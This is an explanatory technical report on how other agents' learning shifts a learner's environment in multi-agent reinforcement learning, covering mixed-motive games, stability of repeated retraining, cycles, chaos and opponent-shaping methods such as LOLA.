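# How other agents' learning changes an agent's environment, and why cooperation depends on beliefs about acceptable agreements

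## What are distributional shift and mixed-motive games?

Multi-agent learning is the part of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in the same environment. Part of what each agent learns is how the others behave. That knowledge goes out of date if the others keep learning, and it may be of little use if unfamiliar agents replace them.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a technical report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, treats this as a safety problem. Machine-learning systems often do badly when conditions differ from those of their training, a difference called distributional shift. Hammond and colleagues name the actions and adaptations of other agents as a key source of such shifts. These shifts can cause trouble even among agents that want exactly the same thing, but Hammond and colleagues consider them "more worrisome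 in mixed-motive settings", where the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Cooperation there depends on the agents' "beliefs about what solutions other agents will find acceptable", as well as on settling on one of many arbitrary conventions.

In a mixed-motive game, unlike a pure coordination problem, communication may not be enough to produce agreement. Two drivers who can speak to each other will quickly agree to keep left, since neither cares which side they choose. A buyer and a seller can talk at length and still fail to reach a deal because each has misjudged how much the other will concede. Hammond and colleagues expect coordination failures to fade as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about one another, but warn that mixed-motive failures may get worse as systems become more capable. Their example is a negotiating agent that trains against too narrow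 a range of counterparts and ends up catastrophically overconfident when the stakes are high.

This claim appears in one paragraph of a long survey, and that paragraph contains no experiment. For the negotiating agent, the survey cites *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021), in which agents trained on different ideas of a fair outcome often failed to cooperate. That study is related evidence, but it did not vary the range of training counterparts or measure confidence. The Cooperative AI Foundation also wrote in *New Report*, its February 2025 announcement of the survey, that most of the dynamics it listed had not yet emerged.

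In this report, an artificial agent's "beliefs" include expectations that are only implicit in its behaviour. For example, an agent that always demands 80 per cent and walks away from less behaves as though it expects others to settle for 20.

### Games played over time

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each player's result depends on what all the players do. This report concerns games that run in steps, called stochastic games or Markov games. At each step the game is in some state, such as the positions of two cars on a road, and every player chooses an action. The state and the combined actions determine each player's reward, a number the player tries to maximize over time, and the probability of each possible next state. Often each player observes only part of the state.

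A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions from what it has observed. To compare policies one adds up the rewards, usually with a discount factor γ (a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1) that makes later rewards count for less. For player 1 the value of a pair of policies is

V₁(π₁, π₂) = the expected sum of r₁(0) + γ·r₁(1) + γ²·r₁(2) + …

where π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies and r₁(t) is player 1's reward at step t. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10. The part of the formula to notice is π₂. The value of player 1's policy depends on the co-player's policy (a co-player is any other agent in the game, friendly or hostile), so an agent cannot work out how good its own behaviour is without knowing or assuming something about the other's.

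A pair of policies is an equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium, if neither player can raise its own value by changing its policy while the other's stays the same. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. Suppose two drivers meet on an unmarked road, and each gets 1 if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right, and 0 otherwise. "Both left" and "both right" are both equilibria, and both are Pareto-optimal. The game itself gives no reason to choose one over the other, which game theorists call the problem of equilibrium selection.

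### Identical, opposed and mixed interests

The two drivers are playing a common-interest game, which Hammond and colleagues define strictly as one in which the players rank all the outcomes identically. Team-mates who win or lose together meet this definition. Two people who both want the same single prize do not, because their interests are opposed.

Chess is the standard example of opposed interests, since whatever one player gains the other loses. In two-player games of this sort, an equilibrium policy guarantees a certain payoff no matter what the opponent does, so a designer can in principle build a strong player without knowing whom it will face. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, point to the superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker that were trained against copies of themselves. The drivers get no such guarantee, since keeping left is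 half of a good equilibrium but earns 0 against somebody who keeps right.

Selling a used car is a mixed-motive game because buyer and seller both prefer some sale to none but disagree about the price. Stastny and colleagues give larger-scale examples, such as states that sign a treaty instead of going to war and litigants who settle out of court. Hammond and colleagues think that nearly all real strategic interactions of interest are mixed-motive. They use "conflict" for any outcome in a mixed-motive game that is not Pareto-optimal, so the term covers both wars and cars that go unsold because of a misjudged price.

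### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Most research on cooperation between learning agents starts from one mixed-motive game, the prisoner's dilemma. Police hold two accomplices in separate cells, and each can stay silent (cooperate with the other) or confess (defect). The table shows the rewards used in *LOQA* (2024), a paper on agents that influence each other's learning. They can be read as years in prison with a minus sign. The first number in each entry is the agent's reward, and the second is its co-player's.

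| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

The agent does better by defecting whether the co-player cooperates (0 against −1) or defects (−2 against −3). The same holds for the co-player, so both defect and get −2 each, although both would have preferred −1. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and it is not Pareto-optimal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), any payoffs will do as long as each player prefers defecting alone to mutual cooperation, mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and mutual defection to cooperating alone.

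When the game is repeated, a player can respond to a defection in the next round. The best-known strategy for doing so is tit-for-tat, which *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen et al., 2017) describes as cooperating on the first move and then copying the other player's most recent move. Anatol Rapoport entered it in two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980, and it won both.

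Two tit-for-tat policies form an equilibrium with full cooperation if the players care enough about the future. Against tit-for-tat, an agent that always cooperates gets −1 every round, for a discounted total of −1/(1−γ). An agent that always defects gets 0 in the first round and −2 in every later round, for a total of −2γ/(1−γ). Cooperating is at least as good when γ is ½ or more. The same threshold applies to an agent that defects once and then cooperates again, which gets 0 and then −3 instead of −1 twice.

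But permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and simple learners tend to reach that one. Foerster and colleagues had two agents play the endlessly repeated game, each improving its own expected return while treating the other as a fixed part of the environment. At the end of 50 training runs, the agents had mostly learned to defect, with an average reward of about −2 per round.

Stastny and colleagues observe that the prisoner's dilemma has a single obvious notion of cooperation, so two well-meaning designers will aim their agents at the same outcome. An agent has to judge whether its co-player will reciprocate, but it hardly has to judge which terms the co-player would accept, because there is only one set of terms. It does have to judge this in a bargaining problem, where several Pareto-optimal equilibria exist and the players rank them differently. A result about the prisoner's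 dilemma therefore cannot settle much about beliefs over acceptable agreements, which Hammond and colleagues' claim depends on.

### How co-players cause distributional shift

In ordinary machine learning, the shift usually comes from the surroundings. An object detector trained on photographs taken at eye level may miss the same cups and chairs when its camera is mounted on a ceiling, because they look different from above. Hu and colleagues use camera angle as an example of a feature that should not affect a detector's output. Engineers often vary such a feature at random during training so that the system stops relying on it.

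Other agents can cause distributional shift even when the physical surroundings don't change. They can do this in two ways, which are easy to confuse.

In one kind of distributional shift, the agent knows its co-player and the co-player changes. Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2019), in *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with repeated rock-paper-scissors. One agent favours paper, so the other learns to play scissors. The first then changes its play, so scissors stops working, and the two can keep adapting to each other indefinitely. For each agent, the rewards for a given action keep changing, which is called non-stationarity. The survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces these changes to the other agents' structured learning process, so an agent can't average them away like random noise but might be able to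 anticipate them.

In the other case, the agent meets a new co-player from a different population. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a suite of tests for groups of learning agents, places agents from the population under test in scenes with unfamiliar individuals, usually alongside some familiar ones. The agents already know the physical environment, so the test isolates their ability to deal with strangers.

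Hammond and colleagues ran a small experiment of this second kind. They adapted one copy of a language model, GPT-3.5, to US driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another copy to Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Another model, GPT-4 Vision, described road scenes to both. The adapted pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the unadapted models. The large gap is unsurprising because the experimenters had taught the two models incompatible habits, but it shows how two agents that are each competent under their own rules can fail together. The experiment doesn't test the part of the claim about mixed motives, because the drivers want the same thing.

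An agent has a better chance of recovering when a familiar co-player drifts than when it meets a stranger, because it has a history to learn from and usually has time to adjust. It may meet a stranger only once, and Hu and colleagues study the extreme version, in which the agent must act on its trained policy with no time to update it. Some situations fall in between. If a company replaces the model behind its purchasing agent overnight, its suppliers' agents face a new co-player under the same name.

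### Self-play and cross-play

To see how much an agent's success depends on particular company, researchers compare two scores. Self-play, in this use, is how well agents do with the partners they trained with. Cross-play is how well they do with agents from separate training runs. (The same word "self-play" also names a training method, in which one learner controls all the players and improves by playing itself, so papers sometimes use it in both senses on one page.)

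*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) gives the current form of the calculation. Researchers train several pairs of agents separately, match every first player with every second player, and record the scores in a square grid. The self-play score is the average along the diagonal, where partners trained together, and the cross-play score is the average of all the other cells. For example, three pairs of drivers might come from separate runs, two of which settled on the right-hand side of the road and one on the left. Every diagonal cell is 1, so a test with training partners alone would find all three pairs perfect. Only two of the other six cells are 1, those that match right with right, so cross-play averages one third and the gap is two thirds. According to *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), self-play training often produces arbitrary conventions like these, which work only among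 agents that trained together.

A small gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because separate runs of the same program differ only in their random starting point and so produce similar agents. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* therefore pairs agents from different implementations of the same algorithm. Mixed-motive games are harder to evaluate because there is no shared team score to put in the cells. Each player has its own score, and any way of combining the scores favours some agreements over others. Stastny and colleagues deal with this by giving an outcome a high score if it is the best one under any of the fairness rules in their experiment.

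With these measures, one can test Hammond and colleagues' claim in parts. One can check whether an agent does much worse when its co-players are learning or unfamiliar, and whether the loss is greater, or harder to repair, when interests partly conflict than when the agents only lack a shared convention. Testing the part about beliefs also requires evidence that deals fail because agents misjudge what others will accept, since the temptation to defect could often cause the same failure.

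## How does a learner's environment change when the other agents learn too?

Researchers designed most reinforcement-learning methods for a single agent in an environment with fixed rules. In the usual model, a Markov decision process, each action in each state has a fixed average reward and fixed probabilities of leading to each next state. The agent doesn't know these values at first, but they don't change while it estimates them. An agent in a game can use the same methods if it treats its co-players as part of the environment, and this works as long as the co-players don't learn.

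### The environment one learner faces

Take a game with one learner and one co-player. Let r(s, a, b) be the learner's reward when the game is in state s, the learner takes action a and the co-player takes action b. Let T(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability that the game then moves to state s′. These two functions are the rules of the game and they never change. The learner, however, chooses only a. Suppose the co-player has updated its policy k times so far and now takes action b in state s with probability πₖ(b | s). The learner's average reward for action a is then

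Rₖ(s, a) = the sum over b of πₖ(b | s) · r(s, a, b)

and its chance of reaching s′ is

Pₖ(s′ | s, a) = the sum over b of πₖ(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

With several co-players, b stands for the combination of their actions. Rₖ and Pₖ are averages over the co-player's possible actions, weighted by how often it currently takes each one. Together they make up the Markov decision process that the learner faces at that moment. When the co-player updates, the weights change, so Rₖ and Pₖ change too, even though r and T do not.

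For example, two warehouse robots share a doorway, and if both head for it at once, they block each other and stay where they are. If the other robot heads for the door 10 per cent of the time, the learner gets through on 90 per cent of its attempts. If the other robot then learns a new route and heads for the door half the time, the learner's success rate drops to 50 per cent, even though the layout of the warehouse is the same.

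Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, states that a lone learner faces a Markov decision process if the other agents are stationary, but not if they learn. A co-player can react to the learner without causing this problem if its rule for reacting is fixed. Tit-for-tat, for example, reacts to every move, but the learner only has to include the previous round's moves in the state. The problem arises when the co-player changes the rule itself. For that reason, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, describe one agent's environment as including the other agents' learning rules as well as their current policies.

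### Old experience in a stag hunt

The stag hunt is a simple game in which one can calculate the effect. Two hunters each decide whether to hunt a stag or a hare, without seeing the other's choice. Catching a stag takes both hunters, but either can catch a hare alone.

| | Co-player hunts stag | Co-player hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Learner hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

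If the co-player hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag earns the learner 4p on average, and hunting hare always earns 3. Stag is the better choice when p is above 0.75.

Suppose the learner gathers its experience while p is 0.9. Stag earns 3.6 on average, so the learner is right to prefer it. Then the co-player updates its policy and p falls to 0.6. Stag now earns 2.4 on average, less than hare. The learner's records of past hunts are still accurate, but if it relies on them it will make the wrong choice.

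How long the mistake lasts depends on how the learner uses its records. Suppose it has hunted stag 1,000 times at p = 0.9 and estimates the value of stag by averaging all its stag hunts. That average doesn't fall to 3, the value of a hare, until it has hunted stag another 1,000 times at p = 0.6. Each of those hunts earns 0.6 less on average than a hare would, for a total loss of about 600. Many deep reinforcement learners have a version of this problem because they store past steps in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. If most of the buffer dates from before the co-player's update, the learner trains mostly on outdated steps. Lin and colleagues call the general difficulty policy drift, meaning that the interaction data don't come from one stable set of policies.

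Single-agent learning is reliable because it averages over a long history. Q-learning, for example, keeps a running estimate of the long-run reward of each action in each state. The standard proof that these estimates converge to the right values requires the learner to adjust them by smaller and smaller steps, so that good and bad luck cancel out. It also requires the right values to stay fixed. When co-players learn, the right values change, and Lin and colleagues conclude that the single-agent guarantees no longer apply.

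The learner could instead give more weight to recent hunts, for example by moving its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result. Starting from 3.6, the estimate then falls below 3 after about seven hunts at the new rate. But a few chance misses can easily mislead this learner. If its co-player never changes and keeps hunting stag 90 per cent of the time, two misses in a row take the estimate from 3.6 to 3.24 and then to 2.92, and the learner gives up on stag for no good reason.

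If the learner records what the co-player did as well as the reward, it can reweight its old hunts as though p had always been 0.6. It counts each hunt that the co-player joined as two thirds of a hunt (0.6 divided by 0.9) and each hunt that the co-player skipped as four hunts (0.4 divided by 0.1). The average reward over the 1,000 old hunts is then 2.4, which is the correct new value. But this calculation requires the co-player's current probability of joining, which the learner does not have.

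If the learner sees only its own rewards, it learns nothing more about the co-player once it switches to hare, because hare gives a reward of 3 whatever the co-player does. If p later went back up to 0.9, the learner could not notice unless it tried stag again.

### Change that responds to the learner

An environment can also change for reasons unrelated to other agents' learning. Suppose the co-player still hunts stag 90 per cent of the time, but stags have become scarcer, so a joint hunt succeeds only two times in three. The average reward for hunting stag is again 2.4. A learner that sees only its average rewards can't tell whether stags have become scarcer or its co-player has become warier, but in either case hare is the right choice for the next hunt.

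Scarce stags will stay scarce whatever the learner does, but the co-player is learning from the learner. If the learner switches to hare and tries stag only 10 per cent of the time, the co-player's stag hunts earn 0.4 on average against 3 for a hare, and it will give up stag as well. The learner now correctly believes that its co-player hardly ever hunts stag, but this is partly because of its own switch to hare. Had it kept hunting stag 90 per cent of the time while its stag hunts were often failing, the co-player's stag hunts would still have earned 3.6 on average, and the co-player might have returned to stag. Some learning rules try to predict such reactions in the co-player's updates and use them.

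In the stag hunt, both hunters going for hare is an equilibrium. It is also the risk-dominant one, which roughly means that hare is the safer choice for a player who has no idea what the other will do. The stag hunt is a mixed-motive game by the strict definition, because when one player hunts hare and the other hunts stag, the first gets a hare and the second gets nothing. But both players agree that hunting stag together is best, so the feedback between two learners can lead to a worse result for both even when they don't disagree over the terms of cooperation.

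### When repeated retraining settles

If every agent keeps adapting to the others, the process may or may not settle. Much of the theory on this question comes from work on performative prediction, which deals with predictions that change the outcomes they predict. For example, when a navigation app predicts that a road will be clear, it sends drivers there and the road fills up. Perdomo and colleagues set out the theory for a single forecaster in 2020, and *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extended it to several.

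In this model, each player i chooses a decision xᵢ, such as the settings of a forecasting model. The data that player i then sees depend on everybody's decisions. With several navigation apps, for example, the travel times each app records depend on the routes that all of them recommend. Under repeated retraining, every player finds the best decision for its data from the last round and deploys it, which produces new data for the next round.

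Whether this converges depends on three quantities:

- γᵢ, the sensitivity, is how far player i's data can move when the players' decisions move by one unit.
- βᵢ is how strongly the slope of player i's loss (its measure of error or cost) reacts to a shift in its data.
- α is how sharply the losses curve upwards around the best decisions when the data are held fixed.

Narang and colleagues combine them into one number:

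ρ = √( (β₁γ₁/α)² + (β₂γ₂/α)² + … + (βₙγₙ/α)² )

If ρ is below 1, there is exactly one stable point, and each round of retraining reduces the players' distance from it to at most ρ times what it was. This requires the data to respond weakly enough to decisions that each correction is smaller than the one before. The condition gets harder to meet as players join. If βᵢγᵢ/α is 0.5 for every player, ρ is about 0.87 with three players but exactly 1 with four, so the guarantee no longer holds.

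A small example shows the possible outcomes. Two learners each predict the average of their own data, and the true average of each one's data is 1 plus e times the other's latest prediction. Both start by predicting 0 and retrain every round, so they always make the same prediction, which the table shows.

| Round | e = 0.5 | e = 1.2 | e = −1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
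| 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 5.37 | −0.49 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 7.44 | 1.59 |

With e = 0.5, the predictions approach 2, where both learners are right because 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. With e = 1.2, both would be right at −5, but each retraining moves the predictions further from it. With e = −1.2, both would be right at about 0.45, but the predictions keep jumping from one side of it to the other, and each miss is 20 per cent larger than the last.

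In this example ρ is √2|e|, so the theorem guarantees convergence only when e is between about −0.71 and 0.71. But the predictions converge for any e between −1 and 1, so a ρ above 1 doesn't prove that learning will be unstable.

Stability also depends on whether influence runs in both directions. Suppose the first learner's average responds to the second's prediction with a factor of 4, while the second's responds to the first's with a factor of only 0.1. Then ρ is about 4, far over the limit. But an error that goes from one learner to the other and back is multiplied by 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, so it dies out. A learner can depend heavily on another agent without instability if the other agent hardly reacts to it.

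Suppose the learners move only halfway towards the new average in each round. With e = −1.2, their predictions quickly settle near 0.45 if they are exactly equal. If they differ at all, the gap between them grows by 10 per cent in every round. The learner with the higher prediction pushes the other's data down, and the other's lower prediction then pushes the first learner's data up.

### Stable points and Nash equilibria

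If repeated retraining converges, it reaches what Narang and colleagues call a performatively stable equilibrium, in which every player's decision is the best one for the data that the players' current decisions produce. This differs from a Nash equilibrium in which effects each player considers. A change in a player's decision affects its loss both by fitting the existing data better or worse and by changing the data. A player that only retrains considers just the fit. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can lower its loss by changing its own decision, even when it considers both effects.

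In the example with two predictions, the stable point is also a Nash equilibrium, because neither learner's prediction affects its own data. The two differ in a market where two firms decide each season how much to produce. The price is 12 minus their total output, and it costs a firm 2q² to produce q units. A firm that retrains takes last season's price as given, and its profit at that price is largest when it produces a quarter of the price. If the firms start with no output, the price is 12, so each produces 3. The price then falls to 6, so each produces 1.5. The next season each produces 2.25, and their outputs continue to approach 2. When each produces 2, the price is 8 and each firm makes a profit of 8. Here ρ is one half, and the distance to the stable point halves each season.

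But this is not a Nash equilibrium. If one firm cut its output from 2 to 1.67, the price would rise enough to increase its profit to 8.33. In the Nash equilibrium, each firm produces about 1.71 and earns about 8.82, while buyers pay 8.57 instead of 8. The Nash equilibrium is therefore better for the firms and worse for their customers in this example. Narang and colleagues leave open how the total benefit to everyone compares between the two kinds of equilibrium in general.

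A Nash equilibrium is also harder to find, since each firm has to know how its own output moves the price. Narang and colleagues can find one efficiently only under quite restrictive conditions. Their results on retraining apply to any number of players and settings, but they assume that losses have a single well-defined minimum for any fixed set of data, which is usually not true of neural networks. They also assume that every player can see the others' decisions, and they test the theory on synthetic data and a partly simulated ride-share market.

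### Cycles

In games with several steps, learning can cycle for a different reason. *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, 2005) studies value iteration, the calculation at the core of many multi-agent versions of Q-learning. Value iteration starts with a guess at how much each state is worth to each player. It uses the guess to calculate the value of each action, lets the players choose based on those values, and uses their choices to update the guess. The rules of the game are known, so random errors in sampled data can't affect the calculation.

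In one of their examples, two players pass a turn back and forth, and whoever has it can keep it or send it to the other.

| | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 keeps the turn** | 1 | 0 |
| **Player 1 sends the turn** | 0 | 3 |
| **Player 2 keeps the turn** | 3 | 1 |
| **Player 2 sends the turn** | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the discount factor is ¾ and player 2 always keeps the turn. Player 1 then does best to send it over, which is worth 9 to her, while keeping it is worth only 4. But if player 1 always sends, player 2 does better by sending the turn back (about 5.1) than by keeping it (4). If player 2 always sends, player 1 gets nothing from sending and should keep. If player 1 always keeps, player 2 should keep too, which is where they started. So for any pair of fixed choices, one player does better by changing.

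In the only equilibrium where the players' policies stay the same over time, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12. Value iteration never settles on this equilibrium. In it, keeping and sending have equal values for each player, so the values don't determine how often to choose each action. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that for any game of this type there is another with identical action values and a different equilibrium. An agent that stores only action values therefore can't work out the equilibrium policy from them.

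They also tried value iteration on randomly generated games. In 26 per cent of the larger games where both players moved at once, with three actions each, none of the update rules they tried reached a steady equilibrium. Yet one of these rules ended in a repeating cycle about 99 per cent of the time. These cycles can be equilibria of a sort, because nobody gains by deviating if everyone knows which stage of the cycle they are in. A learner that doesn't know the stage would see its co-player's behaviour change repeatedly for no apparent reason.

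Cycles also occur in games without states. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) describes two well-known examples, by Lloyd Shapley and James Jordan, in which two standard models of learning end up cycling through six combinations of actions instead of reaching a Nash equilibrium. In one of these models, fictitious play, each player responds to the average of everything the others have done so far, so a long memory doesn't always prevent cycling. In some versions of Jordan's game, the players earn much more on the cycle than they would at the equilibrium.

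### Chaos

Learning can also become chaotic, so that it never repeats and a small difference at the start can grow into a large one. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, give the example of hedge funds that all forecast the same prices and move them by trading on their forecasts. In their model, each fund's influence on the outcome can be thought of as its capital, and L is the funds' total influence. The outcome moves against the forecasts, and it moves more strongly when L is larger. In every round, each fund adjusts its forecasting model a little, by an amount that depends on its learning rate η.

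For a fixed group of funds, Piliouras and Yu prove that the models converge if the learning rates are small enough. But they prove that for any fixed common learning rate, however small, chaos becomes possible once L is large enough. This holds whether L is large because one fund dominates or because many small ones have joined.

In their simulation, the model gives two features weights that add up to 1, so the weight p on the first feature describes it. The stable value of p is 0.7. With a total influence L of 14 and a learning rate η of 0.05, their formula takes p from 0.2 to 0.998, then to 0.84, 0.39, 0.98 and 0.47, and p keeps jumping. At low enough learning rates it settles at 0.7. It follows from the formula that p returns to 0.7 after a small disturbance only if η × (1 + L) is less than about 0.48. At a learning rate of 0.05, L can therefore be up to about 8.5. With L = 14, the funds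 would have to bring the learning rate below about 0.032.

So a learning rate that was safe when the funds adopted it may become unsafe as others enter the market, even if the existing funds change nothing. This illustrates how new learners can make an agent's environment unstable. However, the proof of chaos covers only funds that share one learning rate and start with identical two-weight models. Piliouras and Yu say their work is only a start, and ask whether the threshold appears with other learning methods.

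Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, note recent findings that cycles and chaos become more likely as the number of agents grows. They study Q-learning agents in random networks, where each agent plays only against its neighbours. They derive conditions under which all the agents converge to a single equilibrium, based on how much the agents explore, the payoffs and how likely any two agents are to interact. In their simulations, large groups converge reliably as long as interactions are limited, so the number of agents may matter less than how many others each one interacts with. These are also simple one-step games, so the results don't show how often a group of large neural networks would cycle.

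### Weaker conditions for stability

Researchers have recently studied how far the condition ρ < 1 can be relaxed, and part of the answer is discouraging. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that even with one learner, finding a stable point can be intractable when ρ is only slightly above 1. The problem is then as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which computer scientists don't expect to find a fast method. This holds even when the loss is squared error and the data shift linearly with the decision. The result is about the worst case, and in the example with two predictions a line of algebra gives the stable point. But if computer scientists are right, no fast retraining procedure works in every case.

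Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps*, make the condition easier to check and to satisfy. Players normally can't work out β without knowing how the data respond to them, so they measure instead how much the slopes of the players' losses change from one round of retraining to the next. The curvature α must still be greater than the players' combined sensitivity, but their algorithm adjusts the losses to ensure this. In tests on prediction, oil production and ride-share pricing, it converged faster than five other methods and reached lower losses.

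Changing the losses can, however, make learners settle on the wrong predictions. The two predictions with e = 1.2 ran off to infinity, but if we add a penalty for large predictions that halves each learner's response, they settle at 1.25. The true average at that point is 2.5, so both predictions are half of what they should be. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that such additions may remove the meaningful equilibria altogether.

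Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, remove the sensitivity condition by accepting a looser kind of stability. They start with a case where no stable point exists. Schools often give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below some cutoff, and in Wisconsin's public schools the actual chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff. In an extreme version, every pupil with a prediction of ½ or less gets help and graduates, and nobody else does. If a school predicts 0 for everyone, they all get help and graduate, so it changes its prediction to 1. Then nobody gets help or graduates, so it goes back to 0. If it retrains on only the latest data, it will alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

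If it uses all the data so far instead, its predictions run 0, 1, ½, ⅔, ½, ⅗ and so on, approaching ½. The old data, which slowed the learner in the stag hunt, steady it here. A learner's regret is its total loss so far minus the total loss of the best single model it could have used all along, and a learner has "no regret" if its average regret per round shrinks to zero. More generally, Farina and Perdomo prove that if a no-regret learner picks one of its past models at random each time, the mixture is stable, meaning that no single model would have done better on the data that the mixture produces. This holds however strongly the data react.

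The result extends to any number of players, with some conditions and limits. The losses must be bounded, and the players must draw their models from the same past round, which requires some way to coordinate. The guarantee applies to the random mixture of past models, while the latest models may still fluctuate. The standard methods that Farina and Perdomo use to achieve no regret also assume convex losses (bowl-shaped, without separate dips), which again excludes most neural networks.

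A stable point or stable mixture may also be a poor outcome. Farina and Perdomo mention earlier work with cases in which the stable solution is the worst possible one. The two predictions with e = 1.2 can also get stuck at a poor stable point if they have to stay between −10 and 10. Retraining takes both learners up to 10, where the true average is 13. Each is wrong by 3, but neither has a reason to move because 10 is the closest it can get. At −5, both would have been exactly right. The two hunters who have given up on stag are stuck too. Hare is each hunter's best response to the other, so neither learns anything new by retraining, and they keep getting 3 each when they could get 4.

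## Can an agent do better by predicting how the others will learn?

The learners in the last section retrained on whatever their co-players had just done, without accounting for how their own behaviour would change what the co-players learned next. In opponent shaping, an agent tries to predict this effect and use it. Despite the name, the other player may be a partner as well as a rival.

### The LOLA update

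In these methods a policy is a list of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Write θ¹ for the agent's parameters and θ² for its co-player's, and let V¹(θ¹, θ²) and V²(θ¹, θ²) be their expected returns. The ordinary way to learn is to move the parameters a small step in the direction that raises the return fastest:

θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ · ∇₁V¹(θ¹, θ²)

Here δ is the step size, and the gradient ∇₁V¹ gives the rate at which V¹ changes with each of the agent's own parameters. The calculation holds θ² constant. Foerster and colleagues call an agent that learns this way a naive learner.

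Their alternative is Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA. A LOLA agent assumes that the co-player is about to take a naive step of its own,

Δθ² = η · ∇₂V²(θ¹, θ²)

where η is the co-player's step size, and it maximizes V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), its return after that step. Because Δθ² depends on θ¹, the agent can alter the co-player's step by altering its own policy. For small steps, this leads to the update

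θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ · ∇₁V¹ + δη · (∇₂V¹)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V²

The last term is new, and it is the product of two quantities. The first, ∇₂V¹, measures how much the agent gains when the co-player's policy moves in a given direction. The second, ∇₁∇₂V², measures how much a change in the agent's policy would shift the co-player's next step in that direction. Earlier methods also predicted the co-player's next policy, but only to respond to it.

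### How the extra term leads to tit-for-tat

With the prisoner's dilemma rewards given earlier, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. Suppose the co-player cooperates with probability y in every round. The agent cooperates with probability c if the co-player cooperated in the previous round, and never if it defected. Leaving aside discounting and the first round, the average rewards are

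agent: −2 + 2y − cy

co-player: −2 − y + 2cy

Raising c lowers the agent's reward at a rate of y, so a naive agent reduces c. The co-player gains from raising y only if c is above ½. Once c falls below ½, the co-player learns to defect, and both end up with a reward of −2.

A LOLA agent gains 2 − c for each unit rise in y, and each unit of c adds 2 to the co-player's incentive to cooperate. The extra term is therefore 2η(2 − c), and the agent's total incentive to raise c is −y + 2η(2 − c). If c, y and η are all ½, this is +1, so the agent reciprocates more instead of less. The co-player then learns to cooperate, and c approaches 1, which is tit-for-tat. If the agent instead cooperated at a fixed rate regardless of what the co-player did, the co-player would always lose 1 by cooperating, and the extra term would be zero.

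The agent could do better than tit-for-tat here, because this co-player learns to cooperate fully even if c is only just above ½. An agent that looked further ahead could keep c there and get about −0.5 per round, while the co-player got about −2, hardly more than from mutual defection. William Press and Freeman Dyson described such policies, called extortion, in 2012. LOLA can also stop short of full reciprocity. If η is 0.4, c settles at 0.75, and the agent gets −0.75 per round while the co-player gets −1.5.

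Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on policies with five parameters: the probability of cooperating on the first move and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. In 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81 per cent of the time and averaged −1.06 per round. Naive pairs did so only 20.8 per cent of the time. A separate comparison mixed the two kinds of learner, with the agent's reward first in each entry:

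| | Co-player naive | Co-player uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent naive** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 |
| **Agent uses LOLA** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 |

An agent does better by switching to LOLA whichever method its co-player uses. Foerster and colleagues also tried a more elaborate learner that assumes its co-player uses LOLA. Against a LOLA agent it scored −1.17, worse than plain LOLA's −1.04, so they found no sign of an arms race. But they tested only gradient-based learners, and warned that other search methods might exploit LOLA.

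### What LOLA assumes

To calculate the extra term, the agent needs the co-player's parameters, reward function, learning rule and step size, which rivals rarely disclose.

Foerster and colleagues had the agent estimate the parameters from the co-player's recent moves instead of being given them. They tested this in the Coin Game, where a red and a blue agent each get 1 point for picking up any coin, but lose 2 points when the other picks up a coin of their colour. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters chose their own colour about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for those that relied on estimates.

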